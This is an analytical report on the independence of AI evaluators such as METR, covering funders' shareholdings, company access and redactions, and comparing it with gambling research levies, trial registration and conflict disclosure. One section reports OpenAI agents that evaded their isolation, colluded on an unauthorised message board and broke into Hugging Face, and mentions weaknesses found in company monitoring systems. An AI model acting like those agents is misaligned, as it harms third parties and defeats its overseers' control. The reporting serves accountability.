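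Companies do give METR free tokens, the units of text by which they sell the use of their models. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product, and that an evaluator that accepts millions of dollars' worth of them is not independent. This objection is weak for the tokens used in evaluations, because nobody can test a model without using it. But METR also uses the tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves it money it would otherwise have to raise.

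Two other organisations depend more openly on Coefficient. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on ways to stop untrustworthy AI models from doing harm, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Epoch AI, the research group that built the FrontierMath test with OpenAI's money, lists the large donations it receives on its website. Its *Funders* page shows $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone, and about $34.6 million since March 2025. Epoch has disclosed this funding much better than it disclosed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath, and the figures show how heavily it now relies on one foundation.

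### Donors with shares in AI companies

Coefficient's main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, have invested in Anthropic. Kevin Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, alleged in a social media post that Moskovitz had put Anthropic stock into Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Bass claimed the stock was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that it made up most of the foundation's portfolio. Nobody has confirmed these figures.

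Donors who move their shares into a charity can no longer profit from them personally, which removes the simplest motive for protecting the company. But the charity still has an interest in the company's success, because it can give away more when the shares rise.

An invented example shows how strong that interest might be. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, including $6 billion in one AI company's shares, and gives an evaluator $20 million a year. The evaluator publishes a damning report and the shares fall by 5%. The foundation loses $300 million, or 3% of its assets. If it cut every grant by 3%, the evaluator would lose $600,000, which is unlikely to silence anyone. If the company collapsed, the foundation would lose 60% of its assets, and a matching cut would take $12 million from the evaluator. Bass's claim that METR "cannot afford" to disrupt Anthropic's growth makes sense only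 if the company would collapse, and only for an evaluator that gets most of its money from such a foundation.

Deciding whether to renew a grant gives a foundation a stronger form of influence. To keep staff investments out of such decisions, Coefficient Giving forbids its employees to trade shares in companies on a restricted list or to trade on confidential information. These rules do not stop employees from owning shares, and they do not cover what the foundation's funders own.

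Much more of this money may be coming. In September 2026 Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, or four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan points out that this was a modelled projection, not a commitment, and that it depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has since listed, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

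The $40 billion would go to all kinds of causes, including global health. But even 5% of it would give AI safety $2 billion a year, about twice what Manifund expected Coefficient to spend on it in 2026. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is a fair description of organisations like Redwood and Epoch, but it fits METR less well because METR also has money from governments and much older fortunes.

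### Bak-Coleman's objection

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the two papers on industry influence in technology research, responded in November 2026 to an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The letter set out conditions for "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside an AI company much as resident inspectors work inside nuclear power plants. One condition was that companies should rely on evaluators who are "meaningfully independent".

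Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the forum's members do not meet this condition. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that help start evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether a nonprofit between a company and its evaluator cuts off the company's influence, and imagines the same arrangement with oil companies, a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" and an evaluator called "Cleaner Futures".

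Bak-Coleman's main example of staff movement is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, one of these organisations. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, worked at a Georgetown research centre, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. The Georgetown centre and Longview both had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its donations and considers AI one of the greatest dangers. Bak-Coleman allows for exceptions among the forum's members, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

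The ties are personal as well as professional. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that its building also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to step aside from an audit. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which funders, researchers and company employees live and work in the same few buildings. Its sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith. The article discloses that Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.

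METR responds to such concerns with its conflict-of-interest policy. For each assessment, METR writes down the potential conflicts of the staff involved and asks whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman quotes this test with approval and thinks such an outsider would. He and METR disagree partly about which conflicts should be listed. The test as he quotes it covers staff, so an evaluator could pass it even if a major donor held billions of dollars in shares of the company being evaluated. METR also decides for itself whether it passes, although publishing the conflicts lets readers judge for themselves.

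The forum's letter is a weaker answer because it sets the right standard but relies on the companies to choose evaluators who meet it. When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replied that governments appoint bank supervisors and a bank cannot dismiss them, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also doubted that METR, with about 35 employees, could keep track of a company that employs thousands.

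Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should not own equity in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, as an organisation, meets the equity condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how much weight one gives to free tokens and access, since METR could hardly do this work without them.

Bak-Coleman anticipates the reply that donors have given their shares away and former employees have sold theirs. He answers that he is criticising the structure, not anyone's intentions, and that public trust matters as well as actual influence. This is a persuasive argument about legitimacy but limited evidence of bias, because a map of who paid and employed whom cannot show that anybody changed a finding. The best evidence on whether findings were changed is the evaluators' published work.

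### What METR published about OpenAI

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including Redwood. METR also investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR's president, Chris Painter, then gave the US Senate written testimony on the incident, according to METR's *Updates*. In October a METR employee and a Redwood employee described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

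METR's conduct towards Anthropic is a better test of its independence than its willingness to embarrass OpenAI, which supplies it with models and tokens. The shareholdings that worry critics are in Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so a donor with Anthropic shares has no obvious reason to mind a harsh report on OpenAI. OpenAI also could not have kept the break-in quiet, since the victim was another company.

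### What METR published about Anthropic

In March 2026 METR reported several new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems, after a staff member spent three weeks attacking them. A more serious disagreement was over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company that uses its AI to build better AI may advance faster than anyone can test the results.

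Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the report in which the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

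In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company had crossed its own early warning threshold, which METR considered plausible.

METR published its own estimate on the same day, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI abilities, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as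 fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

This is good evidence that METR will publicly contradict Anthropic on a subject the company considers important. It is less clear that the contradiction hurt Anthropic. A finding of faster progress strengthens the case for regulation, but it might also attract investors, and Anthropic was about to list its shares. The conclusion that catastrophic risk was low also suited the company. The claim about the warning threshold is therefore stronger evidence of independence, because a company gains little from hearing that it may have missed its own warning.

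Readers could not check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This concern is legitimate and would apply even to an evaluator with no conflicts. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions are not much evidence about METR's honesty, but they force outsiders to rely on it.

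### Access and the companies' power over publication

METR's terms have varied a good deal, even within one year.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could examine | What the companies could do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk report on four companies, February to March | Internal models and confidential information | Redact their own confidential information or withdraw without public notice, but not veto the final report |
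| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redact any non-public information |

The right to veto was the broadest power, but Anthropic did not use it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that its comments led to only minor changes, none to the conclusions. Even an unused veto can affect a report if its writers soften it in advance, and a published list of changes would not show that.

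METR admitted to something similar in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It relies on good working relationships with companies, and this affected its decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities.

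Customers and regulators would want a comparison between companies, just as a gambler might want to know which machine takes money fastest, though a careful researcher might leave out a poorly supported claim about anyone. METR's disclosure is the most direct evidence that a company relationship altered what an evaluator published, and organisations rarely volunteer such information. METR stands by its conclusions. It says it was influenced by its need for access. That need would remain even if every donor sold all their AI shares.

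The models METR has tested also show how much access matters. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which their Chinese makers let anyone download and run. METR sometimes tests a model after its release without the developer's help, but it tested no American company's model on the list that way.

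METR may have better terms than most outside evaluators. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that they often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that even the best outside assessments lack features standard in older industries, such as extensive use of non-public information by auditors. METR's arrangement at Anthropic partly meets that standard. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

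Researchers inside the companies may have even less freedom. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on work they cannot publish. That is agenda bias, although the account comes from a single anonymous source.

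### Which way the money could push

Critics of this philanthropy disagree about its effects. Gyges thinks it produces evaluators who are too close to Anthropic to restrain it. Bass thinks it produces alarm, because frightening claims make AI look powerful and bring in more money for the people who study its dangers. An evaluator could hardly satisfy both critics, since METR would seem to be protecting the company if it reported low risk and advertising it if it reported rapid progress. Comparing evaluators with different funders would be more informative. For instance, a government institute and a philanthropically funded nonprofit could test the same model without seeing each other's results.

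There is more reason to think the money favours catastrophic risks over present harms. METR's mission is to study loss of control, not dependence on chatbots or bad medical advice. Transformer counted more than $205 million in grants from Coefficient since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". It found that a small circle of like-minded donors also pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. These programmes could spread a preference for certain topics, much as newcomers spread methods in Holman and Bruner's model.

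The donors probably made that choice out of conviction before AI wealth played a part. Effective altruists worried about AI long before Anthropic existed, and Moskovitz's fortune came from Facebook. Their money may also have enlarged the field rather than diverted it, since Transformer reports that US federal agencies have little interest in alignment research. If so, the donors increased the amount of work on catastrophe without causing the shortage of work on everyday harm. Conviction can bias results too. Transformer quotes researchers who warn that people worried about rogue AI may read too much into a model's behaviour, as scientists once did with apes they taught sign language.

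Donors may also influence which technical subjects are popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in interpretability "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Grants alone don't explain the surge well, because *A genealogy of AI safety* recorded little grant money for interpretability. Anthropic's own example and its job openings may have contributed more to the surge.

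It is harder to tell whether the money favours technical work over campaigns to slow AI down. Some people within effective altruism complain that Coefficient steered researchers towards evaluations and company safety policies, and avoided groups that would try to stop the companies. Their evidence is mostly their own experience and lists of people they believe could not get a grant. Comparing accepted and rejected applications would be a much better test.

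In 2023 METR promoted responsible scaling policies, under which a company strengthens its safeguards as its models become more capable. Many developers later adopted policies based on the idea. Someone who wants to halt frontier AI could say that these policies gave companies a respectable reason to continue, though a supporter could reply that they also gave companies their first stated condition for stopping. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient had funded, but researchers who believed that dangerous abilities could be measured had good reason to propose such policies without a donor's prompting.

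Some sceptics of strict AI rules also have industry ties. An article calling for strong evidence before far-reaching AI policies, for example, had five authors with undisclosed company ties. These five had a more direct interest than METR's donors, because the rules could apply to their own companies.

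## Gambling levies, public funding and compulsory data access

METR refuses AI companies' money, but it can study their confidential records only with their permission. Gambling researchers have long faced problems with both funding and data access. Some governments have responded by making gambling companies pay a levy instead of giving voluntarily, or by making them hand over data. In January 2020 GREO, the Canadian organisation that linked voluntary contributions to greater industry influence, compared how 11 jurisdictions in seven countries supported gambling research. Britain has since introduced a levy, and New Zealand has revised its own.

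### Four separate choices

A levy settles only whether companies must pay. Somebody must also set the research questions, pick the researchers and control the companies' data. GREO's examples show how differently governments have combined these choices:

- New South Wales made casinos pay a levy, but the state treasurer set the rate only if the treasurer and the casino failed to agree on one. GREO therefore considers the payment partly voluntary.
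- Ontario's government-owned lottery operator paid for some research and chose the topics, while GREO picked the researchers and handled all communication with them.
- Massachusetts made casinos pay and let the state's health secretary decide which research to fund, on the advice of a committee that included casino representatives.
- France made online gambling companies give their records to the regulator, which shared them with health researchers. This arrangement provided data but no grants.

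GREO had an interest in some of the schemes it judged. It ran the Ontario lottery's programme and had previously been the province's levy-funded research centre under another name.

A levy set as a fixed percentage of gambling revenue raises research budgets when gamblers lose more, so researchers benefit from the industry's expansion. Massachusetts avoided this by collecting a flat minimum of $5 million a year. Australia's national gambling research centre drew on general taxation, which isn't tied to gambling profits but leaves gambling research competing with other government priorities.

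### How New Zealand divides the bill

New Zealand sets the budget before the levy. The Gambling Act 2003 requires a public health strategy that covers prevention, treatment and independent scientific research. The Ministry of Health estimates the strategy's three-year cost, and ministers divide it among casinos, gaming machines outside casinos, the national lottery and TAB NZ, which takes bets on racing and sport.

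Section 320 of the Act, as reproduced in the New Zealand Gambling Commission's *Relevant Sections of Gambling Act 2003*, gives this formula for each sector:

levy rate = ({[(A × W₁) + (B × W₂)] × C} ± R) ÷ D

A is the sector's share of all the money that players lose, and B is its share of the people who go to gambling help services. W₁ and W₂ are weights that add up to 1, and C is the budget. R corrects for past overpayment or underpayment, and D is the amount players are likely to lose in that sector over the period.

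The part in square brackets is the sector's share of the budget. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for spending and 0.3 for help-seeking, and a sector has 50% of the spending and 70% of the help-seekers. Its share is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 56%. If the budget is $100 million and there is nothing to correct, the sector owes $56 million. If its players are likely to lose $5 billion over the period, the levy rate is 1.12%.

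The actual weights are the other way round. New Zealand Legislation's *Gambling (Problem Gambling Levy) Regulations 2025* (2025) set them at 0.3 for spending and 0.7 for help-seeking until June 2028, which would raise the invented sector's share to 64%. The table applies these weights to the figures in the Ministry of Health and Department of Internal Affairs' *Stage 2 Cost Recovery Impact Statement Problem Gambling Levy 2025/26 to 2027/28*. The budget shares leave out corrections for past payments.

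| Sector | Share of spending | Share of help-seekers | Share of budget | Levy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming machines outside casinos | 37.1% | 54.3% | 49.1% | 1.24% |
| Casinos | 21.2% | 20.4% | 20.6% | 0.89% |
| Lottery | 28.4% | 15.0% | 19.0% | 0.69% |
| TAB NZ | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.1% | 0.74% |

Companies still lobby over the weights. New Zealand's Gambling Commission, which advises ministers on the levy, held a hearing in January 2025. According to its *Report on the Proposed Problem Gambling Levy* (2025), gaming machine operators asked for equal weights, partly because they considered the figures on help-seeking inaccurate. The lottery called those figures the best available measure of harm and wanted to give them a weight of 0.9. Each proposal would have lowered its supporters' payments. On the final budget of NZ$81.4 million, the machine operators would have paid about NZ$5.6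 million more under the lottery's weights than under their own.

The Act also requires the ministry to consult each sector of the industry on its draft strategy, including the research plans, and the commission must then invite operators to a second consultation. The ministry decides which research to buy, but GREO notes criticism that the industry has too much input.

### An incentive to discourage help-seeking

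New Zealand's formula rewards a sector when fewer of its customers use help services, whether because it has made its products safer or because it has kept troubled gamblers away from those services.

Suppose 1,000 people seek help and 700 of them gambled in the same invented sector. Under the actual weights, that sector pays 64% of the budget. If 200 of the 700 stay away, its share of help-seekers falls from 70% to 62.5% and its share of the budget falls to 58.75%, which saves it $5.25 million on a $100 million budget. The sector saves the same amount whether those 200 people never developed a problem or venues didn't tell them about counselling.

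GREO raises this as a possibility, not as something operators have done. A single venue would gain little from discouraging its customers from seeking help, because it would share the saving with the rest of its sector. The number of people who go to specialist services is a poor measure of harm in any case, since only an estimated 7% to 12% of people with gambling problems do so.

The number of New Zealanders seeking help fell by about 45% in ten years, from 6,525 in 2013/14 to 3,615 in 2023/24, while the rate of gambling harm stayed fairly steady between 2014 and 2020. This does not show that operators discouraged people from seeking help. Numbers fell in all four sectors, and because the formula uses each sector's share, an equal percentage fall in every sector would save none of them money. The government has nevertheless reduced the incentive to discourage help-seeking by lowering its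 weight in the formula from 0.9, in New Zealand Legislation's *Gambling (Problem Gambling Levy) Regulations 2016* (2016), to 0.7, where it has been since 2019.

A compulsory levy has not protected New Zealand's research budget. The ministry allocated about NZ$6.7 million to research and evaluation for 2019–2022 but proposed only NZ$5 million for 2025–2028, even though it wanted a larger levy overall. In February 2025 the commission said it had seen no evidence that the strategy had substantially reduced gambling harm, and recommended funding research before expanding services. The ministry replied that evaluations supported many of the individual services, and that harm had not risen even though people were losing more money. Ministers gave the ministry less than the NZ$91.8 million it wanted, and RNZ (2025) reported that the ministry was reviewing the programme.

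### Britain's levy

According to the University of Cambridge, a group of experts proposed a 1% levy on British gambling companies in 2022 and said one of the country's main research funders could administer it. The government adopted a similar levy, which took effect in April 2025 and replaced the voluntary donations that had supported GambleAware.

DCMS's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), from the ministry responsible for gambling, sets the levy rates as a percentage of what companies keep after paying out winnings. Online operators pay 1.1%, casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, and most others pay 0.1% or 0.2%. Unlike New Zealand's rates, these do not depend on how many customers seek help, so companies have no reason to discourage customers from seeking it. But the levy's budget still grows with gambling revenue.

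Half the levy money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national public research funder, shares the research money with the Gambling Commission, Britain's regulator. UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches* puts the research share at £22.1 million for 2025–26. That is about 40 times the £530,000 that GambleAware's predecessor planned to spend on research in the year to March 2014.

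The government promised that the industry "will have no say" in how the levy money is spent, according to Harris Hagan's *Initial Consultation Response on Statutory Levy*. Only officials sit on the levy's programme board, and a ministry official chairs it (Parallel Parliament's *Gambling*). This keeps companies out but gives the government more control. The ministry and the Treasury approve spending decisions, and the Treasury also benefits from gambling taxes.

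The levy removes one way that funding affects who studies gambling. Ministers told the UK Parliament that some researchers had refused voluntary industry money because of its source, and 11 of the people interviewed for "Fair Game" said they would do the same. Researchers who object to industry money can now apply to a public funder.

### The dispute over the £10 million centre

In June 2025 UKRI invited bids to run a research centre worth up to £10 million. Its call for applications described partnerships with outside organisations, including industry, as "essential". Critics feared that gambling companies would regain the influence the levy was supposed to end, according to Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025). UKRI answered that "industry" meant businesses of any kind and that nobody had to work with a gambling company.

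Will Prochaska, director of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads, said the research themes and the original conflict-of-interest policy "could have been written by the gambling industry". He argued that companies are comfortable with studies that trace harm to a gambler's existing conditions or background. The gambling minister replied that the levy board would prevent conflicts of interest (Focus Gaming News, *UK gambling minister says levy board will prevent conflicts of interest*). A board of officials can stop companies from directing the money, but that doesn't settle which past ties should disqualify a researcher.

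By late August UKRI had revised the call seven times. The version on its website, which has a November deadline, bars companies that pay the levy from receiving any of the research money. UKRI also expects researchers not to hold grants from those companies at the same time. Researchers may deal with a gambling company for a limited purpose, such as obtaining data, but they need approval in advance, and the company may not fund or co-author the work. The themes include individual risk factors such as trauma, as well as product design and other company practices. The call still encourages applicants to include "representation from industry".

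Academics disagreed about how to treat researchers who had taken industry money. Rebecca Cassidy, who led "Fair Game", said it was good practice in such fields to make them wait five years, and other academics wanted at least three. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, objected that a ban would exclude nearly every established gambling researcher because they had received GambleAware money. He also said that good behavioural psychologists had avoided the subject because they feared for their reputations.

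McAlaney's objection shows how long the effects of selection by funding can last. If reviewers reward long publication records, public money will favour researchers whom the old system helped to publish. UKRI could counter this by giving less credit for industry-funded papers, much as the public agency did in Holman and Bruner's model. That would be milder than a ban and could let newcomers compete on more equal terms.

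*The battle for the gambling levy millions* (2025), a post on the blog Velvet Glove, Iron Fist, makes the opposite complaint. It says that UKRI changed its terms under pressure from anti-gambling academics and campaigners, and that public health researchers are fighting over the money. The post is openly hostile to them, but its concern is reasonable. A public funder that listens mostly to one camp could produce its own agenda bias, as Delfabbro and colleagues argued about government grants for reducing harm.

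### What the British levy has funded

The centre launched in 2026 under Heather Wardle of the University of Glasgow, with partners in Sheffield, Swansea and London. UKRI describes it as the country's first gambling research centre free from industry involvement. By August 2026 UKRI also listed 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence and 19 partnerships to develop new research. It was also inviting bids for further grants, including some on video games and gambling.

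Some of the projects are about gamblers, including reviews of sleep, neurodivergence and menstrual change. Others cover marketing restrictions, sports sponsorship, local licensing and the commercial causes of harm. None of the 51 titles mentions bet limits or the speed of play, though the projects on national policies or online gambling may cover them. The list shows that public money can support research on what companies do, but it doesn't cover the years before the levy, so it can't show whether that money has changed the balance of the field.

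These levy-funded reviews cover some of the same subjects, so they may provide the independent comparison that Tompson and colleagues lacked. But if their authors once held GambleAware grants, as McAlaney's remark suggests many did, the reviews would still not be fully independent by Tompson and colleagues' standard.

### Access to companies' data

Britain's levy does not give researchers the right to see companies' data. A researcher who wants an operator's records may need both the operator's agreement and UKRI's permission to deal with the operator. The stricter rules on contact with companies could therefore make some studies harder, even though much more money is available for them.

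France took nearly the opposite approach. When it legalised online gambling in 2010, it required operators to give the regulator, then called ARJEL, all their data, including customers' behaviour and transactions. GREO reports that ARJEL let health researchers use these data to study topics such as the early signs of problem gambling. Unlike many of the researchers in "Fair Game", they did not have to persuade a company to give them access.

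The French rule was limited to online gambling and did not cover slot machines in casinos. It also put the regulator, rather than the companies, in control of access to the data. As at the Sydney centre, using customers' records may lead researchers to study gamblers rather than games, and a company can still refuse to take part in an experiment unless the law compels it. GREO does not say whether French researchers' choice of topics changed.

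### Public schemes that asked narrow questions

Ontario's experience is the clearest reason not to expect too much from a levy. The province took 2% of slot machine revenue from most casinos for research, prevention and treatment. From 2000 to 2013 an independent centre distributed the research money, so casinos could neither withhold it nor choose who received it. Critics still said the centre focused too narrowly on the psychology of individual problem gamblers and neglected social and economic causes.

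This may have been because the centre's mission covered only problem gambling. Ontario's government also had its own gambling revenue to protect. The ministry took over the scheme's research money in 2013, and in 2019 the province abolished the fund that the money came from.

Australian governments' joint programme, Gambling Research Australia, produced a lot of work, but in 2010 the Productivity Commission criticised it for not producing research that could guide policies to reduce harm.

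Sweden has had both operator-funded and publicly funded gambling research. The state-owned operator, Svenska Spel, voluntarily funded a research council and a professorship at Lund University. The council's members came from two universities and the national Public Health Agency, and none came from the industry. Yet both the council and the professorship focused on gambling addiction, which usually meant studying people who already had problems. The Public Health Agency's own publicly funded programme followed gambling and health across the population.

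GREO concludes that each Swedish programme suited its funder's interests. That is plausible, but a health agency has its own reasons to study whole populations, and treating addiction needs research too. The comparison also rests on the programmes' stated aims rather than a count of their papers. Still, it suggests that independent reviewers can do little to broaden research when the funder has already fixed the subject.

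What a law or founding document tells researchers to study may therefore matter more than whether payment is compulsory. Massachusetts law required research on the social and economic effects of casinos as well as on addiction, and researchers there compared communities before and after casinos expanded. New Zealand's law prescribes a public health approach, and Baxter and colleagues found that researchers there gave more attention to the gambling environment than Canadian researchers did. But places that write a broad mission into law may already have had researchers with broad interests.

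### Whether these schemes reduce bias

This evidence shows that levies and data laws can remove some of the ways companies could bias gambling research, but none of it shows that they have reduced bias. A compulsory payment stops companies from threatening to withdraw their gifts, and a public research council can stop them from choosing who receives grants. A data law like France's stops them from sharing their records only with friendly researchers. GREO compared the design of these schemes, not the topics or results of the studies they funded.

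Researchers could measure the effect of Britain's change of system by comparing the share of British studies that examine products and company practices before and after 2025, and setting any change against the trend in the United States, where voluntary industry money has been a major source of funding. They would need to track former GambleAware grant holders separately from newcomers to see whether individuals changed topics or the levy attracted different people. The British government plans its first formal review of the levy by 2030.

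## Registration, funding disclosure and jointly funded institutes

A levy needs a government willing to impose one, but researchers, journals and funders can adopt other safeguards while companies still give voluntarily. They can register a study's plan in advance, tell readers who paid for the study, or route the money through an institute that industry and government fund together.

### Heart trials before and after registration

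To register a trial, researchers publicly record its design and its primary outcome, the result by which they will judge the treatment. Registration limits one source of outcome bias. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement on any one measure. A team that tracks ten unrelated measures then has a 22% chance (1 − 0.975¹⁰) of finding at least one apparent benefit. If the team can choose its primary outcome after seeing the results, it can choose a measure that appeared to improve.

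*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The main funder was the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government body.

| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000, none registered beforehand | Published in 2000 or later, all registered beforehand |
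|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |
| Total | 30 | 25 |

The other outcomes in the newer trials are the best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had been free to choose the measure afterwards, between 48% and 56% of the trials could have reported a benefit, close to the older rate of 57%. The range depends on whether the 12 include the two successful trials.

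Kaplan and Irvin considered other causes of the fall. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. Either change could have contributed. Tougher comparisons do not explain the fall, because 60% of the older trials and 64% of the newer ones used a placebo. A loss of industry support does not explain it either, because companies gave money or drugs to 23 of the 25 newer trials. They say they cannot show that registration caused the change.

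The dates are another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 newer trials first received funding before 2000, the year the US registry opened to the public, so their researchers registered work that was already under way. Registration kept them from freely switching outcomes at the end, but it came too late to have much effect on the original design.

Large trials also often find no benefit for reasons unrelated to registration. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) analysed 120 very large trials, of which only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. In *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026), the share of fertility trials without a significant result rose from 60% in 2010–2015 (based on only five trials) to 75% in 2021–2025. Registration had become normal long before this rise, and large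 trials became much more common during it.

A government institute led the heart trials, so the study is better evidence about researchers' freedom to choose outcomes than about pressure from companies. The same freedom could help a company, but Kaplan and Irvin warn that their findings may not apply to industry-sponsored trials.

Registration does not affect which questions researchers ask. One of the 30 older trials exposed the deadly heart-rhythm drugs. Researchers who had judged those drugs by whether they stopped irregular heartbeats could have registered that measure, followed their plan exactly and still missed the deaths. Likewise, a gambling company could fund ten registered trials of warning messages and none of slower gambling machines.

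### Registration in gambling research

Gambling researchers rarely registered their studies until recently. Louderback, Gainsbury and colleagues (2022), in *Open Science Practices in Gambling Research Publications (2016–2019)*, examined a random sample of 500 quantitative studies and found that eight (1.6%) had been registered, six of which were experiments.

Industry-funded researchers had registered one of 30 studies, compared with five of 213 government-funded studies and two of 257 with university, foundation or no funding. These numbers are too small to show a difference. Industry-funded studies were more likely to share their materials and to explain whether their samples were large enough. Louderback and colleagues suggest that industry-funded researchers may do this to answer doubts about their independence.

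*Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling* (McAuliffe, Edson and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 86 studies of safer gambling products and found a similar pattern. Eighty did not mention registration, and the six that did all appeared in 2019 or 2020. Among studies that tested only one kind of measure, every registered study concerned a tool that gamblers could choose whether to use. The sample is small, but it illustrates how registration can become more common without broadening the range of measures studied. The review also covered an unregistered 2005 study of Australian gambling machines, in which a maximum bet of A$1 reduced losses compared with a maximum of A$10.

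Registration also needs enforcement. Louderback and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 gambling papers with their registered plans, in which 65% of the papers had undisclosed departures from the plan. An editor or reviewer can catch this only by reading both the paper and the plan.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict

Funding disclosure leaves the study unchanged and relies on readers to allow for the funder's interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title details two experiments.

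In the first, 147 students acted as advisers or estimators. Advisers closely examined jars of coins, which held $18.16 on average, and suggested what each was worth. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, then guessed its value. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one group with this conflict, estimators saw a note in bold type explaining how the adviser was paid.

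| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure raised the conflicted advisers' suggestions by $4.00. The gap between the suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew by only $2.47, and that increase was not statistically significant. Estimators therefore did not discount the advice enough to offset its greater bias.

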